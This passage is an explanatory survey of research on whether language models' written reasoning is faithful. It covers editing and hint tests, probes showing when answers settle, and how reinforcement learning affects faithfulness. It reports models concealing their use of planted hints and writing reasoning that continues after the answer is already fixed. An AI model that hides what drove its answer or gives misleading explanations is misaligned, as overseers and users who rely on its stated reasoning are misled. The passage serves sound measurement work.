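The simplest tests change the model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, rephrasing the steps, and replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model probably didn't need the steps. The result of inserting a mistake is harder to interpret, because a model may correct the mistake and keep its answer.

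A stricter version resembles correcting a concept. Suppose a model writes that 3 boxes of 4 apples hold 12 apples, adds 5 more and answers 17. If someone changes the 12 to 13, a model that relies on this step should answer 18. Any other answer could just mean that the edit confused the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore counts a step as used only if the model switches to the answer that the edit implies.

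Other tests add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention that. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. In another, which covered 12 open-weight models, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. The two studies tested different models, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend.

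Hint tests cover only one planted influence at a time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning that occurs without any hint. In its example, a model answers "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, so its explanation for at least one of the answers must be wrong.

Researchers can also measure when the answer becomes fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways for two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the final answer from a model's internal values, interrupted the reasoning to make the model answer at once, and had a monitor judge from the text alone whether the model had reached an answer.

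On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. The model was already confident but kept writing as if it were still working the problem out. Stopping as soon as the probes detected a settled answer saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions that require several steps, it saved 30%, so more of the writing came before the answer had settled. Models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probes also found a large shift in the expected answer, so these moments seem to reflect real uncertainty.

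*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in several model families. The likely answer changed from step to step at first, then often became fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. The later steps had no effect on the answer's probability, and leaving them out shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

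These percentages don't measure how much of the reasoning is false. Steps written after the answer has settled may be correct and useful to a reader, even if they didn't influence the result. An answer that settles early may still depend on the steps before that point, and editing tests are needed to determine whether it does.

It isn't clear how training on final answers affects faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites tests in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the tests used only one kind of hint. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.
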